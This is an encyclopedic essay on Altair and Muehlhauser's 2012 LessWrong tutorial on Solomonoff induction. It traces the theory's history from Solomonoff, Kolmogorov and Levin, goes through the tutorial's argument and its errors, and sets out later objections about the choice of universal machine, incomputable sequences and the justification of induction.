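# "An Intuitive Explanation of Solomonoff Induction" by Alex Altair and Luke Muehlhauser

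## From Solomonoff's theory to an unfinished draft, 1964 to 2011

*An Intuitive Explanation of Solomonoff Induction* is a tutorial that Alex Altair published on 11 July 2012 on LessWrong, a group blog about reasoning and artificial intelligence. Luke Muehlhauser had written the first half and left the draft unfinished. Solomonoff induction is a mathematical ideal of prediction. It predicts what comes next by combining the predictions of every computer program whose output agrees with the data so far, giving shorter programs more weight. Nobody can carry this out in full, but theorists use it as a standard for judging practical methods. It is also the predictive half of AIXI, an idealized agent discussed in debates on AI alignment.

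The tutorial is an essay without equations for readers who know no computer science or statistics. LessWrong authors were still linking to it in 2024. It is easy to confuse with Arbital's *Solomonoff induction*, which Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, wrote as a dialogue between characters named Ashley and Blaine.

### The problem of priors

Induction is reasoning from what one has observed to what one has not. A valid deduction guarantees its conclusion if its premises are true, but seeing any number of black ravens does not guarantee that the next one will be black. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, credit David Hume with first stating this problem explicitly: "What is the foundation of all conclusions from experience?" Thomas Bayes and Pierre-Simon Laplace then made the first attempts to treat such conclusions mathematically,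 as probabilities that change with the evidence.

The rule for shifting them is Bayes' theorem: P(H|E) = P(E|H) × P(H) / P(E). In words, the probability of a hypothesis H given evidence E is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis holds, times the probability the hypothesis had beforehand, divided by the overall probability of the evidence. Altair and Muehlhauser illustrate it with a soldier in a trench who is 15% sure that the one enemy left on the field is a sniper. A bullet from 400 yards glances off the soldier's helmet and the figure rises to 60%. A second hit takes it to 98%. (The numbers are only illustrative. The first step implies that a sniper is 8.5 times as likely as an ordinary soldier to make the shot, and the same ratio applied again would give about 93%.)

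The 15% is the prior, the probability given to a hypothesis before the data are seen, and the theorem gives no way of finding it. In ordinary life a prior comes from earlier experience, as when the soldier has met many enemies and few snipers. But learning from that experience also required a prior, and going back far enough leads to a reasoner who has seen nothing. In the encyclopedia article *Algorithmic probability*, Hutter, Legg and Vitanyi (2007) regard the prior as the conceptually harder part of the theorem. It is often straightforward to work out how probable the data are given a hypothesis, but much less clear how to assign the hypothesis a probability before seeing any data.

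Two old rules bear on the choice. Epicurus advised keeping every explanation that is consistent with the observations, and Occam's razor is the advice to prefer the simplest. Suppose a computer prints 1, 3, 5, 7. The obvious hypothesis is that it is listing the odd numbers, so 9 comes next. The formula 2n − 1 + (n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4) fits the same four numbers, but its fifth term is 33. Most people would bet on 9. The two rules conflict if read strictly, because following Occam's razor would mean discarding explanations that Epicurus would keep. They are reasonably compatible as instructions for setting a prior, which can give every consistent hypothesis some probability and the simpler ones more.

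The theory of computation offers a way to measure simplicity. A Turing machine, which Alan Turing described in 1936, is a minimal computer that follows a finite table of rules for reading and writing 0s and 1s on tapes. Every later attempt to define a step-by-step procedure exactly has covered the same procedures or fewer, so theorists count something as computable if some Turing machine can work it out and finish. Turing also showed that a single universal machine can imitate any other, given the right translating program at the front of its input. So any explanation precise enough to run on some computer corresponds to a string of bits for one fixed computer, and one can count the bits.

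The same theory limits the method, because no program can solve the halting problem, which is to determine for every program whether it will eventually stop or run forever. Anyone who tries to test all programs against the data will find some that have printed nothing after a billion steps, and will have no general way to tell whether they ever will.

### Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Levin

Ray Solomonoff studied physics at the University of Chicago, where he also discussed inductive inference with the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. According to Gács and Vitányi (2011), in *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926–2009*, he wanted a completely general theory of inductive reasoning, without the shortcomings he saw in Carnap's. He spent the summer of 1956 at the Dartmouth workshop that gave artificial intelligence its name. John McCarthy, one of the organizers, thought that every mathematical problem comes down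 to finding an input that makes a given machine produce a desired output. Solomonoff suggested that predicting how a sequence continues from its start was an exception. McCarthy wondered whether, if someone saw a machine print the start of the sequence and keep going, whatever it printed next would be a reasonable guess. The participants took the discussion no further.

Solomonoff developed the idea further in a 1960 report for a small research company in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and then in a two-part journal paper of 1964. People usually cite the later date, but in *The Universal Distribution and Machine Learning*, a lecture he gave decades afterwards, Solomonoff put his discovery in 1960. In its modern form, his proposal uses a universal machine that takes coin flips as input. The universal prior of a string of data is the probability that the machine's output begins with that string.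 Any particular n-bit program comes up with probability 2 to the power −n, so data that a short program can produce get a high probability. To predict what comes next, one compares the probabilities of the possible continuations of the data already seen.

Hutter and colleagues use the example of a string of one hundred 1s. Fair coin flips would produce this string with a probability of about 10 to the power −30, the same as any other string of that length, but nobody who saw it would believe it came from a fair coin. Because a very short program can print it, the universal prior makes it far more probable than a patternless string of the same length. The prior follows both of the old rules, since it gives every string that some program can print a probability above zero, as Epicurus's rule requires, and gives simple strings the highest probabilities, in line with Occam's.

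The 1964 paper, *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, was much less finished than this summary suggests, and Solomonoff wrote in its abstract that "few rigorous results are presented". He set out four models of induction, all for extrapolating a very long sequence of symbols. One was equivalent to using Bayes' theorem with priors based on the lengths of inputs to a universal machine. He had strong informal arguments that three of the four were equivalent, and thought it likely but not certain that the remaining one was too.

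One basic difficulty was that the weights added up to infinity. There are 2 to the power n strings of length n, so if each gets weight 2 to the power −n, the strings of each length together weigh 1, and the total over all lengths is infinite. In the 1960 report Solomonoff avoided this by adding a factor that shrinks the weight of longer strings, which Gács and Vitányi call ad hoc. The 1964 paper had a better solution but kept other makeshift fixes. He was most successful in answering the objection that program length depends on the choice of machine. He proved that switching from one universal machine to another changes the length of the shortest program by at most a fixed amount, whatever the data.

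Andrei Kolmogorov independently reached similar conclusions in 1963 and 1964 while studying information and randomness. The length of the shortest program that outputs a given string is now called its Kolmogorov complexity, although Solomonoff came up with the idea first, as a by-product of his work on prediction. Solomonoff's papers attracted little notice until Kolmogorov began to refer to them in 1968.

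Kolmogorov told the young Leonid Levin about Solomonoff's work. Levin found the informal parts hard to digest and built his own framework, which he published with Alexander Zvonkin in 1970. The clean definition used today comes from that publication. It relies on a machine that reads its input one bit at a time, with no marker to show where the input ends, and this avoids the infinite total. Levin also proved that the universal prior has a property called dominance. For any computable way of assigning probabilities, the universal prior always gives data at least a fixed fraction of the probability which that method gives. Solomonoff had proposed something similar in 1964, a combination of all computable probability assignments, but Gács and Vitányi judge its form tentative and overly complex.

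Solomonoff welcomed the new framework with one reservation. Some programs print the observed data and then nothing more, so the probabilities of the next bit being 0 or 1 can add up to less than one. Solomonoff wanted to rescale them, and had a long technical argument about it with Levin and the logician Robert Solovay.

Specialists differ in how they describe what Solomonoff's theory settles. Rathmanner and Hutter wrote that "it can be argued" that Solomonoff solved the problem of formalizing optimal inductive inference. Vitányi, in *A General System for Machine Learning*, an introduction to the 1964 paper, credits Solomonoff with "partially" resolving the old problem of priors, and cautions that nobody can compute the universal distribution.

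### The draft of December 2011

By 2011 the theory had good expositions, but they were demanding. Rathmanner and Hutter wrote their roughly seventy-page exposition because they thought the technical knowledge required had kept the subject "largely unknown and unappreciated" among scientists, but they still needed a fair amount of notation. On 1 December 2011 Muehlhauser posted the opening of something simpler, *Intuitive Explanation of Solomonoff Induction*. He wrote it for beginners with no more than grade-school mathematics, and referred those who already knew the subject to Rathmanner and Hutter. He said he was basically following two tutorials by Shane Legg, from 2004 and 2008, and making them easier. The second is Legg's doctoral thesis, *Machine Superintelligence*.

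In the post, Muehlhauser said he would probably never have time to write the rest, offered the source file, and asked, "Who wants to be a hero and finish this thing?" He had just taken charge of the Singularity Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit that worked on the risks of advanced AI and later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. That same December, in *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director*, he introduced himself as its new head and said he had started there as an intern before the institute hired him as a researcher.

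Altair's position at the time is less clear. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *August 2012 Newsletter* (2012) lists him as a Visiting Fellow and presents the tutorial as a sequel to Yudkowsky's explanation of Bayes' theorem. The institute's *September 2012 Newsletter* (2012) announced that it had hired him, after he finished the tutorial, as a full-time Research Fellow to help make its work on "Friendly" AI more mathematically rigorous. Neither newsletter gives a starting date for the visiting fellowship, so Altair may have had no formal tie to the institute when the draft went up.

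In the draft, Muehlhauser wrote the sections on algorithms, induction, Occam's razor, updating beliefs and the problem of priors, and much of that text reappears word for word in the tutorial. The rest of the draft consists of headings with notes in brackets, such as "[explain the result: Solomonoff Induction]", so the explanation of the method itself is Altair's. A planned section on the contributions of Solomonoff and Kolmogorov never appeared, and the tutorial contains almost none of the history.

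The inherited half also changed. Muehlhauser had printed the formula for Bayes' theorem and promised to explain the mathematics, but the tutorial has no equations for the theory. He had also quoted Legg at length on two replies that Bayesians make to worries about priors, which are that the choice of prior hardly matters with enough data and that other statistical methods have hidden priors of their own. Muehlhauser answered that this only showed that the alternatives were no better. The finished version omits the quotation and his answer, and instead discusses the maximum entropy principle, a rule for assuming as little as possible, and standard priors that spread probability evenly. Both versions are inconsistent about the soldier, who is at first 85% confident that the enemy is *not* a sniper and a few paragraphs later 85% confident that he is.

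The most obvious change is that the tutorial makes a weaker claim. In the draft, Muehlhauser wrote, "As it turns out, there is an exact recipe for finding truth", and said it dated from the 1960s. The tutorial describes Solomonoff induction as "the closest thing we've found so far" to such a recipe. It also includes several qualifications, one of which is that nobody has time to follow the recipe, which the draft called "the problem".

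The draft's claim was too strong even as history. Solomonoff's 1964 work contained few rigorous results, and the exact version is largely Levin's. A commenter on the draft made a more fundamental objection, arguing that no theorem can show that Solomonoff induction finds the truth about our world, because we do not know the world's mathematical underpinnings. Theorems can only show that it does better than certain other methods across all possible inputs. The commenter also warned Muehlhauser that calling a problem "conclusively solved" when it is not could take away readers' sense of wonder, and recommended Richard Feynman's habit of letting an audience glimpse unsolved problems.

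Another reader objected to Muehlhauser's statement that following the recipe would take until long after the heat death of the universe. This makes the calculation sound very long but finite, when no finite amount of time is enough because of the halting problem. The tutorial keeps the line in its introduction, qualified with "roughly speaking", and gives the correct account in a later section.

The softer wording may have been influenced by these comments, but Altair did not explain it in the tutorial. The revision was also incomplete. Three paragraphs after offering the closest thing found so far, Altair and Muehlhauser still write of what we can do "once we know the exact recipe for finding truth".

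## The tutorial's argument, step by step

### What an algorithm for truth would have to do

Altair and Muehlhauser open *An Intuitive Explanation of Solomonoff Induction* by wishing for a recipe that would tell anyone what is true, and then explain what a recipe is. Their example is a procedure for finding the largest number in a list. You note the first number, replace it whenever you meet a larger one, and stop at the end of the list. The next step is always clear. For the list 21, 18, 4, 19, 55, 12, 30, the procedure takes 13 steps and gives 55.

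The schoolbook scientific method does not meet that standard. It has four steps: make an observation, form a hypothesis that explains it, test the hypothesis with an experiment, and then either accept the hypothesis provisionally or form another. Terms like "explain" and "test" are too vague for a machine to follow, and the last step does not cover a result that neither confirms nor disconfirms the hypothesis. Much of the tutorial is an attempt to repair these four steps.

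The tutorial also uses "truth" in a narrower sense than it first appears to. The recipe will take in data and return the rule that produced them, rather than judge statements true or false. In the tutorial's example, a parent comes home to find a chair against the refrigerator and fewer cookies in the jar on top. The daughter may have climbed up, a very short thief may have broken in, or the parent may have taken the cookies while sleepwalking. Normally the parent could use memories to decide between these explanations. A parent who had lost all memories would have to use Occam's razor, and would notice that the thief story needs extra assumptions: a break-in, a taste for cheap cookies and an unusually short burglar.

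Assumptions are hard to count without a definition of what counts as one. The number sequence 1, 3, 5, 7 is a clearer case. The rule that continues it with 33 instead of 9 adds a product to the odd-number rule. That product is zero for each of the first four terms and 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 for the fifth. Because the product can be multiplied by any constant, the four known numbers are consistent with any fifth term. The longer rule contains the shorter one plus the product, and this difference in length can be measured in bits.

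Readers also noticed uneven arithmetic in the example of the soldier in the trench. The first shot multiplies the odds of a sniper by 8.5 and the second by about 33, although two identical shots should count equally. One commenter defended the figures by arguing that two hits in a row are much less likely to be luck than one. Another replied that squaring the ratio for two hits is the same as applying it twice. A bigger second factor would make sense if, for instance, snipers improved their aim between shots, but that isn't part of the story. The uneven factors and the swapped starting figures were both still in the online copy of *An Intuitive Explanation of Solomonoff Induction* in August 2026. Neither affects the main argument, which doesn't use the numbers again.

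### Data as bits, hypotheses as inputs

Altair's half begins with the claim that 0s and 1s can represent any data. A nerve cell either fires or does not, so a lifetime of experience amounts to one very long string of bits. If nerve cells turn out to be more complicated, Altair relies instead on the laws of physics, which should also fit into a string. Interleaving several strings into one can represent events that happen at the same time.

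Some readers objected that the time between two neuron firings can take any value on a continuum, and that quantum field theory and general relativity both use real numbers, which may need infinitely many bits. But Altair's argument doesn't need the full claim in this passage. The method works on a record of observations, and any sense organ or instrument of limited precision produces a record that fits into finitely many bits. A commenter also objected to the remark that a bit string giving the position of every particle in your daughter's life "really is your daughter", because a representation is not the thing it represents. The rest of the argument doesn't depend on that remark.

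Altair turns next to hypotheses, starting with a Turing machine that has an input tape, a work tape for scratch calculations and an output tape. A universal machine's input begins with a translating program, which Altair calls a compiler. Suppose the compiler for a squaring machine is 1011000. To square 42, which is 101010 in binary, the universal machine needs the input 1011000101010. To square 43, only the last bit changes. A single string now specifies both the machine and the number given to it.

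Altair next makes the tutorial's central claim. Every algorithm corresponds to an input to the universal machine, so if some algorithm generated the data, the set of all inputs contains every hypothesis, including the odd numbers, the sniper and the daughter. A parent listing explanations for the missing cookies could go on for days without thinking that a spouse took some to work, but under Altair's assumption, a list of all bit strings includes every explanation.

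A system is Turing complete if it can simulate any Turing machine, which makes it at least as powerful as one. In this part, Altair mistakenly calls a system Turing complete if it is *at most* as powerful as a Turing machine. By that definition, a computer that only plays tic-tac-toe would qualify, and so would ordinary algebra, which Altair says a few sentences later is not Turing complete.

### One half for every bit

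The procedure itself is short. Run every input through the universal machine, keep those whose output matches the data, and discard the rest. (Nobody can finish this, because of the halting problem.)

Altair uses "matches" loosely. Read literally, it would admit only programs that print the data and nothing more, and these predict nothing. The output must *begin* with the data. Several commenters stressed this, because it isn't enough for the data to appear somewhere in the output. A tiny program that counts 0, 1, 10, 11, 100 and so on will eventually print any string, so it would match any data without helping to predict what comes next.

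Altair weighs the surviving programs by imagining that coin flips chose the true one, with one flip for each bit, so every additional bit halves a program's probability. The tutorial gives three sample programs that all output the data but does not calculate their shares of the probability, which are as follows.

| Program | Length | Weight | Share of the three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 01001101 | 8 bits | 1/256 | 0.999992 |
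| 0011010110000110100100110 | 25 bits | 1/33,554,432 | 0.0000076 |
| 1000111110111111000111010010100001 | 34 bits | 1/17,179,869,184 | 0.000000015 |

Each program's share is its weight divided by the sum of all three weights. The shares depend only on the differences in length between the programs. The first program is 17 bits shorter than the second, so it gets 2 to the power 17, or 131,072, times as much weight. Altair keeps the longer programs because all three fit the data so far and the next observation might rule out the shortest.

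One commenter asked why all programs up to some length should not get equal probability. Doing so gives much the same result. Suppose every string of 34 bits is equally likely. Of these, 67,108,864 begin with the 8-bit program, 512 begin with the 25-bit program, and exactly one is the 34-bit program. If the machine never reads past the end of the short program, all 67 million strings in the first group do the same thing. The ratios between these counts are exactly those in the table. This explains the weights if one accepts that programs are chosen by coin flips, but it doesn't show that the world resembles a program chosen that way, which Altair simply asks the reader to imagine.

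The mathematics that the tutorial leaves out begins with a more careful idea of a program. Hutter's *Universal Learning Theory* (2011) uses a machine that reads its input in one direction only and never erases its output. A string p is a *minimal program* for the data x if the machine has read all of p, and nothing beyond it, at the moment it writes the last bit of x. The universal prior, in the notation of Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, is then

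M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)),

where the sum runs over all minimal programs p for x, and ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits. This equals the probability that the machine, fed coin flips, produces output beginning with x. To predict, write x1 for the data followed by a 1. The probability that the next bit is 1 is

M(x1) / M(x).

If the three sample programs were the only ones, and the first would print a 1 next while the others would print a 0, the prediction would be 1 with probability 0.999992. (With all programs included, the probabilities for 0 and 1 can add up to slightly less than one, which is the shortfall that Solomonoff wanted to rescale.)

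No minimal program for x can be the beginning of another. If p is minimal and q is p with extra bits on the end, the machine runs on q exactly as it does on p and writes x before it reaches the extra bits. It has not read all of q by then, so q is not minimal. Any endless run of coin flips therefore starts with at most one minimal program for x, and the weights are probabilities of mutually exclusive events.

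Altair writes that adding the weights does not count any probability twice because the hypotheses are mutually exclusive. That is true only if no program is the beginning of another, a requirement the tutorial never mentions. Without it, the weights would add up to infinity, as in Solomonoff's early attempts, because the extensions of the 8-bit program would add another 1/256 at every further length. When a reader asked in the comments how the total could be finite, Altair confirmed that this requirement was the answer. It still allows infinitely many programs. In the set 0, 10, 110, 1110 and so on, no member is the beginning of another, and the weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16, ... add up to exactly 1.

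The squaring example has a related gap, since the machine needs a way to detect that the compiler ends after seven bits. Leon Lang's *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* describes a standard solution: put the length of the description in front of it. In a simplified version, the seven-bit compiler becomes 1110 111 1011000. The three 1s before the first 0 mean that the length is written in three bits, the next three bits give the length as seven, and the compiler follows. The prefix adds seven bits, but it lets the machine determine where the compiler ends.

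### The scientific method, rewritten

Altair now returns to the four steps. An observation is a string of bits. Forming hypotheses means generating every input to the universal machine, and a hypothesis explains the data if its output matches them. The experiment is to wait for more data and run the programs for longer. The last step needs no new hypotheses, because all of them are already on the list. Every program whose output still matches the data stays, with a weight set by its length.

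This repairs the faults that Altair and Muehlhauser found at the start. "Explain" now has an exact meaning, and a neutral result is impossible because each program either matches the new bits or doesn't. Altair concludes that the procedure leaves no place for a scientist's bias and that the only remaining problem is to run it efficiently. That goes too far, because the procedure never finishes, and the tutorial itself defines an algorithm as a procedure that gives its output after finitely many steps.

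The new version also leaves out much of what scientists do. They choose what to measure and intervene to see what happens, whereas this method only predicts the next bit. A reader asked in the comments to see the bit string for Newton's law F = ma, and the discussion showed that a "hypothesis" in this sense is very different from a scientific law. A program has to reproduce the whole record of observations, so it would need routines for picking out objects in the raw sensory data and assigning them masses, and F = ma would be only one part of it. Altair agreed, and added that the method cannot handle a question such as "What if Jupiter was twice as close?" the way an ordinary theory can, because someone would first have to find and isolate the relevant part of the program.

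Nobody produced the string. One commenter had estimated that the Standard Model of particle physics would take 27,000 bits in the programming language Mathematica, and guessed that defining the necessary functions on a universal machine might take 50 times as many, or about 1.35 million bits for the laws alone.

### Bayes' theorem and the biased coin

One reader of *An Intuitive Explanation of Solomonoff Induction* liked it but noticed that it introduces Bayes' theorem at length and then doesn't use it at the end. Programs either match the data or don't, so no probability seems to get updated. Altair largely agreed. The tutorial included the theorem because Muehlhauser had written that half first, and Altair would probably have left it out if he had written the text from scratch.

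Altair then wrote a short companion post to show that Solomonoff induction fits with Bayes' theorem. Let H be a program and E the data. The prior P(H) is 2^-n, where n is the length of H in bits. The likelihood P(E|H) is 1 if the program's output begins with E and 0 if it does not. The denominator of Bayes' theorem is the sum of prior times likelihood over all programs, which equals the total prior of the programs that match the data. The posterior probability of a matching program is its prior divided by that total. Updating therefore means deleting the programs whose output doesn't match the new data and rescaling the probabilities of the rest so that they sum to 1.

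Suppose the next bit contradicts the 8-bit program, the shortest of the three samples. The other two keep their weights, but the total is now far smaller, so the 25-bit program's share jumps from under 8 in a million to 512/513, or about 99.8%. The 34-bit program gets the remaining 1/513.

The same reader's harder objection was that treating every hypothesis as simply right or wrong excludes ones like "this coin lands heads 75% of the time". Another commenter suggested giving a weight of 75% to a program that always predicts heads and 25% to one that always predicts tails. This fails as soon as the coin has shown both sides, as in HHTHTHH, because both programs have then been ruled out.

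A better reply came from a commenter who pointed out that programs can contain random bits. For example, a base program could read two further bits from its input for each flip, printing T if they are 00 and H if they are 01, 10 or 11. Each complete input (the base program plus a particular string of further bits) is still a deterministic program that is right or wrong. But three of the four possible pairs give heads, so the bias appears in the number of inputs that fit.

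HHTHTHH has five heads and two tails. Each head allows three pairs and each tail allows one, so 3^5 = 243 strings of additional bits produce the sequence. Each string has 14 bits and so contributes a factor of 2^(−14), or 1/16,384. The total weight of the family is

(weight of the base program) × 243/16,384.

An ordinary Bayesian would calculate the likelihood of the sequence for a 75% coin as (3/4)^5 × (1/4)^2, which is also 243/16,384, or about 0.015. Deleting programs has the same effect as Bayesian updating, because each head removes a quarter of the family's remaining weight, which multiplies it by 3/4, and each tail removes three quarters, which multiplies it by 1/4. Programs with three quarters of the family's remaining weight predict heads on the next flip.

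A program for a fair coin copies one input bit per flip, so its family keeps 1/128 of its weight after seven flips, while the biased-coin family keeps 243/16,384. That favors the biased coin by a factor of 1.9, which is worth slightly less than one bit of program length. If the fair-coin program is 10 bits shorter, seven flips are far too few to make up the difference. When the coin really lands heads 75% of the time, each flip adds about 0.19 bits of evidence for the biased coin on average, so making up 10 bits takes around 53 flips.

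Two bits per flip are enough only because 75% is a whole number of quarters. For a probability such as 1/3, no fixed number of bits is enough, but a program can keep reading bits until they determine the outcome. Troiani and Murfet call programs that use the rest of their input as random bits "samplers", and count them among the minimal programs that make up M(x).

They also prove a theorem that covers any statistical model with unknown parameters, as long as the model's probabilities are computable, vary smoothly enough and stay above some fixed minimum. A coin of unknown bias qualifies if one excludes biases very close to 0 and 1. For each such model they construct one sampler that gives any data the same probability as the full Bayesian calculation, to within a factor of about 5.2, regardless of how much data there is. So Altair was right to tell the reader that probabilistic hypotheses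 require no change to the theory, although the tutorial describes only programs that match the data or fail to, and doesn't explain how such hypotheses fit in.

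## Does it find the truth? Objections and replies, 2011 to 2026

### The missing guarantee

In *An Intuitive Explanation of Solomonoff Induction*, Altair and Muehlhauser call the method the closest thing yet to a recipe for truth, but they don't state the theorem that comes closest to supporting this claim. The theorem is about log loss, which is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability a predictor gave to what happened. A predictor that gave the actual next bit a probability of 1/2 loses one bit, and one that gave it 1/4 loses two. The probabilities of successive bits multiply, so their logarithms add, and a predictor that gives a whole string x the probability P(x) loses −log P(x) in total.

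Suppose M is a mixture of predictors, and one of them has weight w and gives x the probability P(x). Then M(x) is a sum in which one term is w × P(x) and no term is negative, so M(x) ≥ w × P(x). This is dominance. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

[−log M(x)] − [−log P(x)] ≤ −log w.

The left side is the mixture's extra loss compared with that one predictor. A predictor with weight 2^(−100) can therefore outperform the mixture by at most 100 bits in total, however long the sequence. Sterkenburg (2026), in the chapter *Solomonoff Induction*, gives essentially this proof. It requires no assumption about where the data come from, so the limit holds even if an adversary chooses every bit.

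The mixture loses a hundred bits if it gives the actual outcome half the rival's probability on 100 occasions. The theorem doesn't specify when those occasions come. It is also purely comparative, so if every rival predicts badly, the mixture may too. And it concerns predictions, whereas the tutorial promises to find the rule that produced the data. If two programs always print the same output, their relative weights never change, so no amount of data will show which one produced it.

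Leon Lang proves a related result in *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity*. If one of the processes in the mixture generates the data, possibly with some randomness, then the expected prediction error summed over the whole future is finite, and the process's weight sets a limit on it. Because the total is finite, the expected error shrinks toward zero, and the predictions approach the true probabilities. Lang thinks this resolves the old sceptical puzzles about learning from experience, given the "reasonable assumption" that our universe is computed. In the questions at the end, though, Lang is unsure whether the universe is computed.

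Yudkowsky's dialogue on Arbital, which appeared on LessWrong in March 2021, presents Solomonoff induction as a gold standard whose error exceeds that of the best computable predictor by only a bounded amount. In its example, a baby's innate wiring amounts to a 75-megabyte program, so the baby can out-predict Solomonoff induction by only about 75 megabytes of data before the method catches up.

### Which universal machine?

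Altair concedes that a hypothesis can be longer or shorter depending on which universal machine runs it, but writes that this is "generally agreed not to be a concern". The reason is that switching machines changes program lengths by at most a fixed amount, a result from Solomonoff's 1964 paper. If machine A needs a c-bit translating program to imitate machine B, A's universal prior gives any data at least 2^(−c) times the probability that B's gives, so the total log loss of predictions based on A exceeds that of predictions based on B by at most c bits.

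Let B be an ordinary universal machine, and let A be a machine built from it. If the first bit of A's input is 0, A prints the tutorial's odd-looking sequence, 1, 3, 5, 7, 33 and so on. If the first bit is 1, A runs the rest of the input on B. Then A is universal and c is only 1. But after seeing 1, 3, 5, 7, anyone using A will assign a high probability to 33, because that rule now has a one-bit program. If 9 comes up instead, the one-bit program is ruled out and A's predictions match B's from then on. A's loss on the 9 is much larger than B's, but its loss on 1, 3, 5, 7 was smaller by almost as much. Its total loss on the five numbers is exactly one bit more than B's.

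One bit is harmless, but c can be much larger. A designer could make A run B only when the input starts with a million 1s, and reserve the shorter inputs for hand-picked predictions. For any two machines c is fixed, but it has no upper limit across all pairs. Sterkenburg points out that the difference in complexity per bit shrinks to nothing if someone fixes two machines and then looks at longer and longer data, but can be any size if someone fixes the data first and then picks the machines.

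A commenter on Muehlhauser's 2011 draft illustrated how this could affect ordinary science. A psychologist gives 400 people a survey of 10 questions, each with 8 possible answers. Each answer takes three bits, so the data set is 12,000 bits. The commenter argued that a program to translate between machines would be much longer than this, so any estimate of the data's complexity would depend entirely on the choice of machine. That is plausible for everyday programming languages, since an interpreter is usually far larger than 12,000 bits (1,500 bytes), but it need not be true of two very simple machines.

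The usual reply is that enough data outweighs the difference, and another commenter on the draft said that people who are short of data can usually gather more. In the Arbital dialogue, Blaine tests this on a machine rigged in favour of a stupid hypothesis, that every bit has a 99% chance of being 1. The stupid hypothesis gets a one-bit program, while Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance of a 1 from the share of 1s so far, needs 200 bits. If about half the bits are really 1s, Laplace's rule gains more than two bits per observation on average and overtakes the stupid hypothesis in under 100 observations. For the stupid hypothesis to stay ahead for long, the machine would have to make every sensible alternative billions of bits long, and Blaine thinks that anyone who proposed such a machine would make their own foolishness obvious.

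This is a good reply for a robot with a camera, which takes in billions of bits, but it is not much use to the psychologist, who has 12,000. Lang suggests that the shorter the history of observations, the more we should trust the priors that evolution gave us. Sterkenburg notes that for any two versions of Solomonoff induction, there are some sequences on which their predictions never converge, even with endless data.

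So Altair is right about the long run, for any two machines chosen in advance, but wrong about the general agreement. According to Sterkenburg, many people see the choice of machine as a main challenge for the theory, and its defenders do too. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, call the dependence on a description language "one major issue", and Hutter has defended the theory for decades.

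Their solution is to give the machine a second input tape that holds all the information the observer already has, such as a snapshot of the internet. A program can then use any existing programming language by pointing to it on the tape, just as the words "Text of Hamlet" specify the whole play to a reader who knows where to find a copy. Ebtekar and colleagues then prove a sharper version of the guarantee. Apart from a constant that depends on the machine, a rival's advantage is at most the amount of information about the data that its code contains and the tape does not. For example, a program with next year's sports results built in would easily predict them better, but nobody can write that program yet.

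This largely deals with the practical worry, because any language the observer has access to now has a short description. But two people with different information start from different priors. Altair and Muehlhauser wanted a method that everyone could agree gives the correct priors in all situations, and this version does not provide one.

### Sequences that no program can print

The true hypothesis might be incomputable, meaning that no program can print the data. Altair replies that Solomonoff induction "would converge to this sequence, but would never predict it exactly". An endless series of fair coin flips is a problem for this claim. Almost certainly no program prints the series, and the method's probabilities settle near 1/2, which is the right forecast for a fair coin, but they don't converge to the sequence.

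A worse case comes from an argument that the philosopher Hilary Putnam published in 1963 against Carnap's inductive logic, the project from which Solomonoff's theory grew. For any computable predictor, we can build a sequence that defeats it. At each step, we compute the probability that the predictor gives to a 1, based on the sequence so far. If this is at least 1/2, we write 0, and otherwise we write 1.

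Laplace's rule is a good example of a predictor that a simple sequence can defeat. After k 1s in n bits, it gives the next 1 a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2). To build the sequence, we always choose the bit that the rule considers less likely, or 0 if there is a tie. The probability of a 1 starts at 1/2, so the first bit is 0. It is then 1/3, so the second bit is 1. The next two probabilities are 2/4 and 2/5, which give 0 and 1, and the sequence alternates this way forever. The pattern is easy to continue, but Laplace's rule never gives the actual next bit a probability above 1/2, so its log loss is at least one bit at every step.

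The construction works on any computable predictor, and the sequence it produces is computable because the predictor is. So no computable predictor can learn every computable pattern. Solomonoff induction does, so it must be incomputable, regardless of practical limits on time.

One can also define the defeating sequence for Solomonoff induction itself. This creates no contradiction, because no program can carry out the steps, so the sequence is incomputable. But the method never gives the actual next bit of this sequence more than a 1/2 chance, so Altair's claim that the method would converge is false.

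Altair's better argument is that nothing else could predict an incomputable sequence either. Readers of the 2011 draft had the same exchange. One imagined that the digits of a physical constant matched a known incomputable sequence, and complained that Solomonoff induction could never give this hypothesis any probability. Another replied that knowing about the match would not help anyone win a prediction contest, because a human brain is computable and can't work out the digits either.

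The guarantee makes this reply precise. After n bits of its defeating sequence, Solomonoff induction has lost at least n bits. A computable rival of weight 2^(−100) can do at most 100 bits better, so it has lost at least n − 100. Someone who gave every bit a probability of 1/2 would have lost exactly n. So no computable rival can beat coin-flipping on this sequence by more than a fixed amount, which depends on the rival's weight.

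Sterkenburg objects that this reply applies two standards. It requires rivals to be computable because people can use only computable methods, but the method it favors is incomputable. Levin's framework partly avoided this problem. It admits any prior whose values a program can approximate from below with increasing accuracy, including the universal prior. But a prediction is a ratio of two such values, M(x1)/M(x), and when both estimates are rising, the ratio can rise or fall. A program's estimates of the prediction eventually converge, but no single step is guaranteed to improve them.

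### Does it justify induction?

Near the end of the tutorial, Altair writes that philosophers wondered how induction could be justified and that Solomonoff induction "gives them an answer". Ebtekar and colleagues give a small example of the problem such an answer must solve. An unknown rule turns each whole number from 0 to 18 into a number in the same range. It turns 4 into 4, 8 into 8 and 11 into 11, and the task is to predict what it turns 0 into. About 288 quintillion rules fit these facts, and each of the 19 possible answers has an equal share of them. Most people would say 0, but a rule with an added product, like the tutorial's rule that gives 33, fits just as well and gives 9. The past success of simple rules doesn't justify choosing 0, because reasoning from past problems to the next one is also induction.

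One argument tries to derive a preference for simplicity from probability alone. Blaine presents it in the Arbital dialogue, which credits Yudkowsky with inventing or reinventing it. Probabilities add to 1, so at most 100 programs can have a probability of 1% or more. There are infinitely many programs, but only finitely many of any given length, so beyond some length every program has a probability below 1%. The same is true of any other threshold, such as one in a million. Any prior that covers all programs must therefore eventually assign lower probabilities to longer ones.

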